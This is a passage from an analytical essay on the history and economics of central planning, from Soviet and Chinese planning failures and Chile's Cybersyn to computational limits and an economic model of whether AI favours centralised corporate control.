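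The Soviet record is a poor test of Lange's scheme because he wanted planners to raise the prices of scarce goods, and Linz reports that Soviet planners did not. Lange thought bureaucracy was a greater danger to socialism than misallocated resources, and the experience of Soviet factories partly supports his view.

### Plans on paper and in factories

Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, so they met them in whatever way was easiest. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible, because the plan measured chandeliers by weight. (The best-known example, a factory that fills its quota with one gigantic nail, is a cartoon from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.)

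Managers also hid what their factories could do. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with Soviet managers who had left the country. A manager who beat the target this year could expect a higher one next year, so it was safer to beat it narrowly or not at all. Linz describes managers doing the same at the planning stage, asking for more materials than they needed and reporting less capacity than they had. Planners knew about this and demanded more than managers said was possible, which gave honest managers a reason to lie.

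When supplies failed to arrive, factories sent out a *tolkach*, or "pusher", who got hold of them through favours, barter and nagging. These deals broke the rules, but production would often have stopped without them.

Much of the Soviet economy was never centrally directed. Workers could mostly choose their jobs after Stalin's death, and households chose what to buy from whatever the shops had. In the later Soviet decades, private plots took up about 3% of farmland and produced roughly a quarter of farm output. Eugène Zaleski compared Stalin-era plans with their results in *Stalinist Planning for Economic Growth* (1980) and concluded that a single coherent national plan was a myth. Officials kept changing many separate plans and fitted them together after work had begun.

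If ministries and managers made so many of the decisions themselves, central planning doesn't deserve all the blame for Soviet failures or all the credit for Soviet successes. The private plots also suggest that people often did better where planners left them alone.

Even decisions that reached the top weren't necessarily attempts at good planning. In "Commissars and Cars" (2003), Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory used archival records to study how Stalin's government handed out cars and trucks in the 1930s. They found that political favours explained the pattern better than economic need did, so better information about where trucks were useful wouldn't have helped much.

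### China's famine of 1959–61

China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, almost all in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise quickly. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) provides the most careful evidence that rigid planning caused many of the deaths.

In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, grain production fell from 142 million tonnes in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, and the state raised its share of the harvest from 19% to 24%. What remained in the villages in 1959 still came to 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that 804 would have been enough to prevent mass death. Even heavy labour and healthy child growth required an average of only 1,871. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so some places must have had far less than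 others.

They then found that deaths during the famine were higher in places that grew more food. A province with 10% more grain per person had about 1.4% more deaths, after allowing for population and urbanisation. In normal years there was no clear relationship.

Officials had exaggerated harvests during these years, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count how many rural people born in each year were still alive in 511 counties. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born in the famine years.

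Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance. It aimed to take all the grain villagers didn't need to eat or plant, and calculated this surplus from past harvests. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so quotas usually reflected production at least two years earlier and stayed the same if the current harvest failed.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food. The government expects one bad year in five and sets quotas so that all three will eat equally well on average.

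| Tonnes of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer in every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, the more fertile region starves even though there is still plenty of food overall, because its harvest falls by more tonnes while its quota stays the same. If the government could adjust the quotas after the harvest, each region would have 112 tonnes.

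To estimate how many deaths inflexible procurement caused, Meng and colleagues compared each province's expected harvest with its actual one. Larger shortfalls were associated with more deaths. Their estimate is 43% of famine deaths, or 32% after adjusting for how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap. Also controlling for the year brings the estimate back to 43%.

These figures are rough because there are few provinces and the historical data are poor even after the corrections. The method also can't distinguish deaths caused by taking too much grain from deaths caused by sending help too late. But fanaticism alone is unlikely to explain the geographical pattern, because the more fertile provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

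Inflexible procurement did not make famine inevitable. The Chinese state took almost 30% of the national harvest at the peak in 1960 but only about 10% by 1965. Harvests per person later fell by 5–10% on several occasions without another famine. The planners were not much better informed than before, but by taking less grain they left villages a larger margin for error.

### Where central direction worked

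The Soviet Union industrialised quickly. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that it grew faster in the four decades after 1928 than most countries that had been equally poor, with Japan the main exception. The state put much of its steel into building more factories. It also judged managers by output instead of profit, so they hired farm workers whom private firms might have found unprofitable to employ. Allen's simulations suggest that forcing peasants onto collective farms, which led to famine in 1932–33, added only modestly to this growth.

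*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), by Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues, is less favourable. It estimates that Stalin's policies left people worse off between 1928 and 1940, by the equivalent of about a quarter of their consumption, than if the trends of tsarist Russia had continued. The gains came after 1940, too late to benefit many of the people who had borne the losses.

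Growth slowed sharply after about 1970, when few spare farm workers were left to move into factories. This fits Hayek's argument fairly well. A planner can build steel mills by copying foreign ones, but improving thousands of products every year depends on details that only the people making and using them know.

Market economies have planned successfully too, especially in wartime. The United States at first gave urgent military orders priority ratings, but officials handed out so many top ratings that they were little help in identifying the most urgent orders. In 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan replaced the ratings with quotas for just three metals (steel, copper and aluminium). Government agencies divided the metal among contractors, who decided how to use it and made a profit. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944.

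The Manhattan Project and Apollo are better examples of a few leaders directing an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak and produced an atomic bomb within three years of the army taking charge. Apollo employed about 400,000 and put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

But their leaders accepted that they could be wrong. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody could tell which would work. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor with about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for. Some physicists thought this excessive, but the reactor soon shut down because of an unforeseen effect, and the extra tubes allowed it to run. At NASA, the engineer John Houbolt bypassed his superiors to argue for sending a small separate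 craft down to the lunar surface. NASA's leaders had favoured other plans but changed their minds.

Neither project had to solve Mises's problem, because both bought materials and labour at prices set by the surrounding market economy, and the government was willing to pay almost anything. Each also had a single goal, and everyone would know whether it had been achieved. Central planners running a whole economy have to choose between millions of goals, most of which they cannot see.

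### The dispute over technocracy

Glen Weyl drew a broader lesson from planning in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), two years before he co-wrote "How AI Fails Us". He uses "technocracy" for the view that experts with formal training should make most policy and the public should judge only the results. He argues that every formal model leaves out something important, and that experts tend to miss whatever doesn't affect people like themselves. If outsiders can object only after they see the results, nobody corrects the model until a disaster has happened.

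His examples include the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, which he describes as both congested and deserted. He also discusses Western economists who relied on a past relationship between unemployment and inflation that did not hold in the 1970s, when both rose.

Weyl calls *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, perhaps the definitive treatment of the subject. Scott's central idea is that states make what they govern "legible", simplifying it so that they can measure and control it, and in doing so often destroy things they couldn't see. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with neat rows of spruce. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy.

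Scott thought simplification led to catastrophe only when combined with three other conditions: excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. He therefore put much of the blame on unchecked power, though his book is often quoted against planners.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), Scott Alexander complains that critics always choose the same few failures. He offers compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the American interstate highways as counterexamples in which officials overrode public opposition. If most such schemes turn out well, James Scott's book may be a collection of rare exceptions. Alexander also says the famous failures don't fit Weyl's definition of technocracy, because the Soviet leaders weren't chosen for their training and Brasília's architect never tested his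 design against an alternative.

Alexander thinks that "technocracy" mixes up five separate questions:

- whether somebody designs a system or it evolves by itself
- whether a fixed rule or human judgement makes the decisions
- how democratic the government is
- how much weight experts get compared with the public
- whether anyone consults the people affected

He is most interested in the second and defends fixed rules because they are harder to corrupt. An admissions officer can quietly turn down applicants from a disliked group, but anyone can inspect the formula for an exam score.

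China's grain quotas were a fixed rule of this kind. Meng and colleagues point out that quotas which ignored local reports gave officials less reason to lie about the harvest. But such quotas also meant that a truthful report of a failed harvest couldn't lower the quota. This is consistent with Alexander's view that rules and judgement each work better in some situations, but it suggests that people need some way to make an exception to a rule when following it would cause deaths.

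In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he hadn't researched some of his targets well. He denied opposing formal rules, which he designs for a living, and said he objected to imposing them without explaining them in terms that other people accept. He also rejected desegregation as an example of technocracy, since community activists had campaigned for it for decades before the courts acted.

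Alexander is right that a list of disasters can't establish how often planning fails. But the severity of the failures matters too, since many good highways wouldn't make up for one famine. That is a reason to ask what turns an ordinary planning mistake into a catastrophe.

### Ignorance and unchecked power

Some failures, such as the design of Brasília and economists' misjudgment of inflation in the 1970s, come almost entirely from ignorance. Both happened under elected governments, so democracy didn't prevent them, but the results were an unpleasant city and some bad years for the economy. At the other extreme, better statistics wouldn't have stopped Stalin's police from shooting around 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

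The famines are harder to classify because politics made the planners' ignorance worse. The 32–43% of Chinese deaths linked to rigid quotas therefore cannot be attributed to ignorance alone. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the 1959 harvest, and Mao cut meetings of the party's small Standing Committee from two a week to six a year.

The leaders also ignored information they had. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned them of the danger of famine in July 1959, months before the state collected that year's grain. Mao dismissed him, and the state took a larger share of the harvest than before. It made no systematic response to the famine until the summer of 1960. Ignorance can't explain much of that delay, though it might explain the original quotas.

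Historians still argue about whether Stalin intended the deaths in the Soviet famine. Weyl says that he didn't, and that he distrusted the people who reported hunger, treating them as agents of his enemies. Others, including Anne Applebaum in *Red Famine* (2017), believe that he used hunger as a weapon against Ukraine. In January 1933 his government ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food. In the order, it blamed enemies of the state for organising the exodus, which fits Weyl's account of a leadership that explained away bad news. But the order also shows that the leaders knew people were fleeing and chose to send them back.

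Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. India had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence, though it remained very poor for decades. Newspapers can report hunger early, and governments that want to be re-elected have to act on the reports. Even Mao acknowledged part of this in 1962, when he told party officials that without democracy they wouldn't know what was happening below them.

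Elections and newspapers offer much less protection against slower harms. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's higher death rate in ordinary years led to more extra deaths, compared with China, every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine caused. Few of those deaths made the news, and voters rarely removed a government over them.

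## Planning by computer in the Soviet Union and Chile

Gosplan probably had time for only one or two rounds of balancing a year, and its lists of goods were far too short. Computers looked like the obvious remedy for both problems. Soviet scientists proposed a national planning network in the early 1960s, and Chile's government tried a smaller system ten years later. The Soviet network was never built and Chile's lasted less than two years, so neither is much evidence of how well a fully computerised plan would work. They better show who resists such a system and what happens to one whose inventor wanted it to distribute control.

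### The Soviet network

Viktor Glushkov ran an institute in Kiev for cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. In 1962 he proposed a three-tier network called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. Up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces would send data over telephone lines to as many as 200 centres in large cities, which would connect to a main centre in Moscow. Any terminal would also be able to contact any other.

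Glushkov calculated that the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if planners kept using paper. In 1957 Khrushchev had moved decisions out of Moscow by putting regional councils in charge of much of industry. Gerovitch (2008) describes the result as chaos, because factories in the same supply chain often answered to different councils.

OGAS would have sped up central planning without replacing it. According to the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have made economic decisions by plan instead of by market prices, but it would have used computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance. Glushkov also hoped for electronic payments, perhaps doing away with cash. The Politburo would have stayed in charge of the whole system.

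It is hard to tell whether this would have concentrated control or spread it. Managers who could contact any other factory might have arranged their own supplies without a *tolkach*, but Moscow could also have watched every deal they made.

Glushkov expected the network to save about five times its cost over fifteen years. Some accounts put the cost at 100 billion rubles, nearly as much as the whole country's capital investment in 1975, but Glushkov recalled a cost of at least 20 billion and a return of 100 billion. His figures fit the ratio of five, and a cost of 20 billion would have taken a little over 1% of investment each year.

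He presented the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, had promised to back it. But Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, missed the meeting, according to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. The network would have belonged to a rival body, the Central Statistical Administration, and he saw it as a threat to his ministry. He suggested using computers for simpler jobs, such as controlling lights and music in henhouses so the hens would lay more eggs.

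The Politburo neither approved nor fully rejected OGAS. A party congress in 1971 endorsed only more computer systems for local management, and Glushkov never got the money for the national network.

The historian Benjamin Peters blames this kind of rivalry for the failure. In *The Soviet Internet*, Peters (2016) rejects the idea that Soviet technology was too backward, since the armed forces already had working networks. *How Not to Network a Nation*, an extract from his book on e-flux Conversations, compares OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which grew out of state subsidies and cooperation between researchers. He concludes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists."

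Military networks don't entirely settle the technical question, because connecting a limited number of radar stations is easier than getting reliable production figures from 20,000 workplaces. But Peters's explanation fits the events of 1970 well, and it complicates the picture of a Soviet economy run from one office. Even in a one-party state with hardly any private industry, a single minister, Garbuzov, could help block a project that would have put the whole economy on one network. He was unelected and probably protecting his own budget, but he still acted as a check on central control.

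### Beer's design for Chile

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidential election in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The historian Eden Medina (2006) writes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* that fewer than a quarter of the firms the government took over in the first year had been on its list of planned takeovers, partly because workers sometimes seized factories themselves.

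Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official at the state development agency, CORFO, had to help manage all this. He wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had applied cybernetics to the steel industry, and Beer arrived in November 1971. Their project became known as Cybersyn.

Beer wanted the government to see only the problems that factories couldn't solve for themselves. Engineers would visit each plant, choose about five figures to track, such as energy use or the share of workers absent, and decide what range was normal for each. The plant would send its figures to Santiago every day. If absences at a textile mill jumped, a program would estimate whether this was a one-off or the start of a trend.

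A serious problem would set off an alert, which would at first go only to the mill's government-appointed manager, who would have a fixed period to deal with it. If the figures stayed abnormal, the alert would pass to the committee for the textile industry, then to CORFO's management, and finally to senior officials in a special operations room. Beer called choosing this period "designing freedom", because a longer period left the factory alone for longer.

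This was a clever answer to Hayek's objection that planners can't collect what people on the spot know. Most of that knowledge could stay in the factory. The government would get a few numbers and act only when a problem persisted.

The project had time on only one mainframe computer. It communicated through telex machines, which send typed messages over a network. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn* that the team found 400 of these machines unused in storage. The system's four parts had reached very different stages when the army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973.

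| Part | Purpose | What ran before the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between the nationalised firms and Santiago | The government used it regularly |
| Cyberstride | Software to spot problems and send alerts | It processed factory data, but alerts did not follow Beer's route |
| Checo | A simulator for testing economic policies | Experiments only |
| Opsroom | A room with seven chairs and wall screens for senior officials | A prototype with few working functions |

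By May 1973 the team had connected 26.7% of the nationalised industries to some degree, and these earned about half of the sector's revenue.

### Did Cybersyn spread control or gather it?

Most of the evidence that Chile's system spread control comes from the plans for it. Allende told Beer that the system should be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Beer wanted workers to design the models of their own factories, and planned simple operations rooms with blackboards for them to use. A few of these ideas were put into practice. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, workers used the production figures as a basis for bonuses, but the factory dropped the project when its government-appointed manager left.

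The system that ran was much more centralised than Beer's design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the factories' figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the factory managers. This removed the design's main protection for the factories. Their freedom depended on officials in Santiago waiting before they looked at the results, but nothing required the officials to do so.

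Engineers were supposed to build the factory models with committees of workers, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. One member of the team wrote to Beer that he hadn't seen a single manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea, and that people accepted the work as long as it made traditional management more effective.

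The tools also appealed to governments that did not share the ideals behind them. Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive regimes, invited Beer to build similar systems. He had warned that if a government adopted only some parts of his invention, those parts could become "instruments of oppression".

Cybersyn improved the Chilean government's information much more than it increased its power. CORFO could send Allende a daily report based on figures a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months. But knowing about shortages sooner didn't give him a way to stop inflation, hoarding or the American cuts to Chile's credit. The critics who called Cybersyn an electronic Big Brother were right that data flowed to the government, but they greatly overestimated what the government could do with it.

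Its most important use relied on telex messages and had little to do with computers. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open and where fuel and trucks were. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 drivers striking.

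The strike is directly relevant to the fear that technology will remove people's leverage over their governments. The telex network weakened the strike by helping the government make better use of the few drivers who cooperated. But the government still needed those drivers, and had to bring three senior officers into the cabinet to end the strike. During a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the network could locate trucks but couldn't protect them from attack. The army, whose cooperation Allende needed most, removed him a few weeks later. If the trucks and soldiers had been autonomous machines under his control, neither the strikers nor the generals would have had the same leverage.

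### Was computing power the missing piece?

Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error. He later came to think that computers had made this unnecessary. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. He still saw some use for markets, partly because computers had limited capacity.

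In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who had been advising a plywood company, published a method for getting the most out of limited resources. The method, now called linear programming, could produce better plans.

Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 120 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 metres and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 2 metres and 1 hour. The planners decide that a coat is worth 5 points and a blanket 3. The best plan is 30 coats and 30 blankets, which is worth 240 points and uses all the cloth and labour.

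The calculation also produces a "shadow price" for each input, which is how much the total would rise with one more unit of that input. With 4 more metres of cloth, the workshop could make one fewer coat and three more blankets, a gain of 4 points, so cloth has a shadow price of 1 point a metre. The same reasoning gives 1 point an hour for labour.

Shadow prices are a good reply to Mises, because they give planners the common unit that he thought only markets could provide. They could also let planners give up some control. A manager who can make a bag from 1 metre of cloth and 2 hours of labour knows that these inputs are worth 3 points, and can decide whether to make it without seeing the rest of the plan. Some of Kantorovich's colleagues favoured publishing such prices and letting factories trade, as an alternative to Glushkov's network.

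The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks how long the calculation would take for a whole country. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on them, and ε is how far the answer may be from the best plan. If m grows along with n, the computing time grows roughly as n^3.5, so planning for a thousand times as many goods takes about 30 billion times as long.

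The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and the solving time grows from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

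Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error, ε. Publishing shadow prices doesn't help either, since nobody knows a faster way to compute them than to compute the plan itself. Planners could split the economy into parts and solve each one separately, but then each part would behave much like a firm and ignore what the others needed.

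Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They pointed out that most products use few others directly. A loaf needs flour and an oven but no ball bearings. A computer can skip the empty entries in the table of inputs and repeat the rounds of material balancing until the plan balances. If each of Shalizi's 12 billion goods had 100 direct inputs, 20 rounds would take 24 trillion multiplications. A machine that did a trillion a second would finish in 24 seconds, though it would need an enormous memory.

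The two estimates differ so much because they are for different problems. The rounds of balancing find a consistent plan when there is one fixed way to make each good. Shalizi's calculation finds very nearly the best plan when there are many ways to make things and not enough inputs for all of them. Cockshott has also proposed quick methods for choosing between production techniques, but they don't guarantee a result close to the best.

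A planner might reasonably settle for less than the best outcome, since real markets don't reach it either. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years also depends heavily on the computer and the method. By his own figures, a computer a thousand times faster than the desktop he assumed would finish in about a year. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows only as about n^2.4. In theory it would cut the thousand years to around six months on the same desktop, though it isn't practical yet. Computing power was an obstacle for Glushkov, but it is probably no longer the main one.

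Bad data is a harder problem to solve. *Towards a New Socialism* proposes that workplaces send planners details of their production methods over a network, but managers who would falsify paper reports could falsify these too. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with this. Honest data also has to be cleaned, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling. Some useful knowledge is never recorded as data, although a 2025 economic model considers whether AI could change that.

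Someone must also choose the plan's goal. In the workshop example, if the planners decide that a blanket is worth 6 points instead of 3, the best plan becomes 60 blankets and no coats, and the calculation is correct in both cases. Kantorovich avoided setting these values by having planners fix the proportions of goods in advance, such as one coat for every blanket, but someone still has to choose those proportions.

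Cockshott and Cottrell propose a partial solution in which people would earn credits for their work and spend them in shops. If a product sold for more than the labour that went into it, the planners would make more of it. This would take most decisions about consumer goods away from the planners and provide the feedback from users that Shalizi thinks any workable system needs. It would help less with railways and hospitals, because shoppers don't choose between competing ones.

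Citizens could vote on a plan only in outline, because nobody could read billions of entries. A vote to build more hospitals leaves officials to decide which towns get them, and Shalizi argues that filling in such details involves values just as much as the original vote did. A dictator can't have an opinion about every good in every town either, so he has to leave most of the plan to his staff. They will settle it through bargaining and favouritism, much as Stalin's officials did with trucks.

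## A model of when AI favours central control

Planners in Moscow and Santiago had to find out what people in thousands of workplaces knew and act on it before it went out of date. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could make both tasks much easier. Brynjolfsson is at Stanford, and Hitzig was at Harvard and OpenAI when they presented the paper.

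The model is much smaller than a planned economy, with one headquarters and a few local managers. It compares the outcomes when headquarters owns the assets and when the managers own them. The owner decides anything the contracts leave open, so ownership stands for control.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Suppose a chain has two cafés, each with its own manager. The managers and headquarters can all put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what local people like to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the income. Those who could do well without a deal get a larger share, so ownership affects how much effort each makes.

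The result depends on three quantities:

- v is what one more hour of a manager's effort adds when she and headquarters have only her café to work with.
- λ (lambda) is the coordination gain. If λ is 2, the same hour adds twice as much when headquarters can run both cafés together.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy, the fraction of v that the manager could produce without headquarters.

The model splits income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. There are six orders. A manager joins before headquarters in three of them, and then adds only what her café can earn on its own. She joins second, right after headquarters, in one. In the other two she joins last and completes the group. An extra hour therefore earns her the following:

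| Part of her reward | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| All three work together | a third of the hour's full value | a third of the hour's full value |
| She works with headquarters only | λv/6 | v/6 |
| She works alone | 0 | αv/2 |

The first row is the same either way. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λv/6 is greater than v/6 + αv/2. Multiplying both sides by 6 and dividing by v gives the condition:

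λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if λ is 2, α is 0.3 and v is £60, then in the last two rows she gets £20 under central ownership and £19 if she owns the café. The condition narrowly holds, since 2 is more than 1.9.

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés, because it can then do more with one manager or with none. So if the condition holds, everyone tries harder when headquarters owns both. Extra effort raises the total value, because nobody receives the full value of their own effort and so everyone does too little under either arrangement.

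The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't show that the managers should own the cafés. If α were 0.5, the threshold would be 2.5 and the managers would work less hard for a central owner. But headquarters would still work harder, which might more than make up for it.

All three parties reach a deal and run the cafés together under both arrangements, so central ownership only changes how hard people work. The coordination gain in the formula therefore leaves out a benefit people might expect from a headquarters, which is stopping two cafés from making incompatible plans.

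### When knowledge can't move

The model can represent Hayek's objection to planning by treating local knowledge as a second kind of asset. Suppose each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the customers, and she can't pass this on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can't use the second when it has a deal with only the first one's manager. The coordination gain disappears from the second row of the table, so the manager earns £10 under central ownership and still earns £19 as an owner. Headquarters also gains nothing from owning the cafés, because it can't run them alone. The managers should therefore own them, however large λ is.

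AI weakens this result by turning knowledge into something a company can store and copy. Some of this knowledge was already written down and only needed digitising. Some is skill that people can't fully explain, which a system may learn from examples of their work, as a customer-service assistant does from transcripts of the best agents' calls. AI also finds patterns that nobody knew about, for instance in fraudulent payments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but that Walmart's head office can now work this out from its till records.

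Once headquarters can own the knowledge, the first condition applies again, and central ownership still wins only if λ is large enough.

### How much headquarters can handle

Headquarters also has to make use of everything it receives. The general version of the model has N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then more efficient if

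λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés, an α of 0.3 and a λ of 2, the condition fails when headquarters can handle six cafés but holds when it can handle seven.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ | Does λ = 2 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.73 | No |
| 6 | 2.28 | No |
| 7 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.37 | Yes |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can now process hundreds of pages at once, search large collections of documents and answer more cheaply. If the formula's condition fails at K = 6, that doesn't show that separate ownership is better, because the formula leaves out headquarters' extra effort.

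The exact thresholds depend heavily on simplifying assumptions. The model assumes that a manager and headquarters can produce nothing together if headquarters owns her café but hasn't processed it. If they could still produce as much as they would without coordination, the condition would hold from K = 4. The model also assumes that separate owners get no coordination gain until all ten have a deal with headquarters, which favours central ownership. If any two of them could get the gain, the threshold at K = 10 would rise from 1.37 to 17.5. The model can therefore show which changes favour headquarters, but a real company can't use it to determine whether it has reached the point where it should centralise.

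### Could AI help the managers more?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the official reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise control but points out that headquarters has knowledge of its own. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow the franchise manual. If AI can copy the head office's skills, a café owner may no longer need one. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it.

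In the model's terms, Goldfarb thinks AI will raise α. If λ is 2, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the two-café threshold to 2.2, and the condition fails. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow outwards, but argue that headquarters will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone. Their argument assumes that α stays low, which Goldfarb disputes.

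Goldfarb adds that online platforms such as Shopify already help millions of small sellers with payments and logistics while leaving them to run their own businesses. Such networks are hard to fit into the model because it doesn't let managers work together without headquarters. If two café managers could work together and got the same coordination gain, the threshold at an α of 0.3 would rise from 1.9 to about 2.3. But a platform's sellers depend on its owner, who can change their fees or remove them from the platform. Goldfarb acknowledges that his argument relies on many people having access to AI and on developers continuing to compete.

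Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, offer another model, which separates autonomous AI from AI that only assists. In their economy, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable "solvers". Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI. This result is some of the best theoretical support for the critics' view that autonomy itself matters, though it concerns who earns more, not who gives orders. The model also gives a reason why companies would want autonomous systems even if nobody cared about beating humans.

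Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss three reasons why control might stay dispersed:

- People may keep an advantage in physical skills, reading faces and handling rare cases for which there is little data.
- Distance causes delays, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth.
- Laws may require a human decision or stop companies from merging, and people may simply prefer a human judge.

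In their workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) reply to the first objection that it "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI able to do all the cognitive work that people do. That is a fair reply to other economists at the workshop, but the model itself fits that premise awkwardly. The whole comparison depends on a manager's effort, which would hardly matter if AI could do all her thinking. The model is more informative about a period in which AI can copy much of what managers know but companies still need them to learn new things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also softened the abstract of the published chapter, changing the draft's claim that AI "shifts" the best place for control to a claim that it "can shift" it.

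### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Economists in the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, make a more basic objection. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that some knowledge can't be turned into data. A bank manager may sense from a borrower's posture and his behaviour last year that he is hiding something. Someone would have to decide which details to record, and that decision already requires the judgement the system was supposed to learn.

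The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no amount of instruction could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves, but argues that business is much harder to learn than driving because it involves human intentions. That may be true, but a bank could still prefer a system that cannot reproduce some of a manager's hunches if it makes better decisions on average.

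The objection is stronger when nobody has the knowledge yet. Sony's research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Customers couldn't have told a planner that they wanted one, because they only discovered this once it existed. *Austrian Economics and Knowledge* (Bylund, 2026) similarly distinguishes problems of knowledge from uncertainty about the future. The model deals with knowledge that a manager already has, so raising K wouldn't help here.

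Morita ran Sony, and he overruled his own staff to launch the Walkman. The example therefore supports having several companies that can each try something, but gives little support for letting local managers decide. An economy of a few dozen highly centralised companies could still discover new products, though probably fewer than an economy with thousands of companies.

Economists disagree about whether AI could make such discoveries itself. Peter Boettke, an Austrian-school economist, argues in an interview with Licon that AI works within fixed parameters and can't reproduce the open-ended creativity of markets. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) replies that any testable version of this claim is already failing. A direct comparison would help. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning methods by experiment,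 but acknowledges that it doesn't yet give them a common discovery problem to solve.

### Evidence from shops and factories

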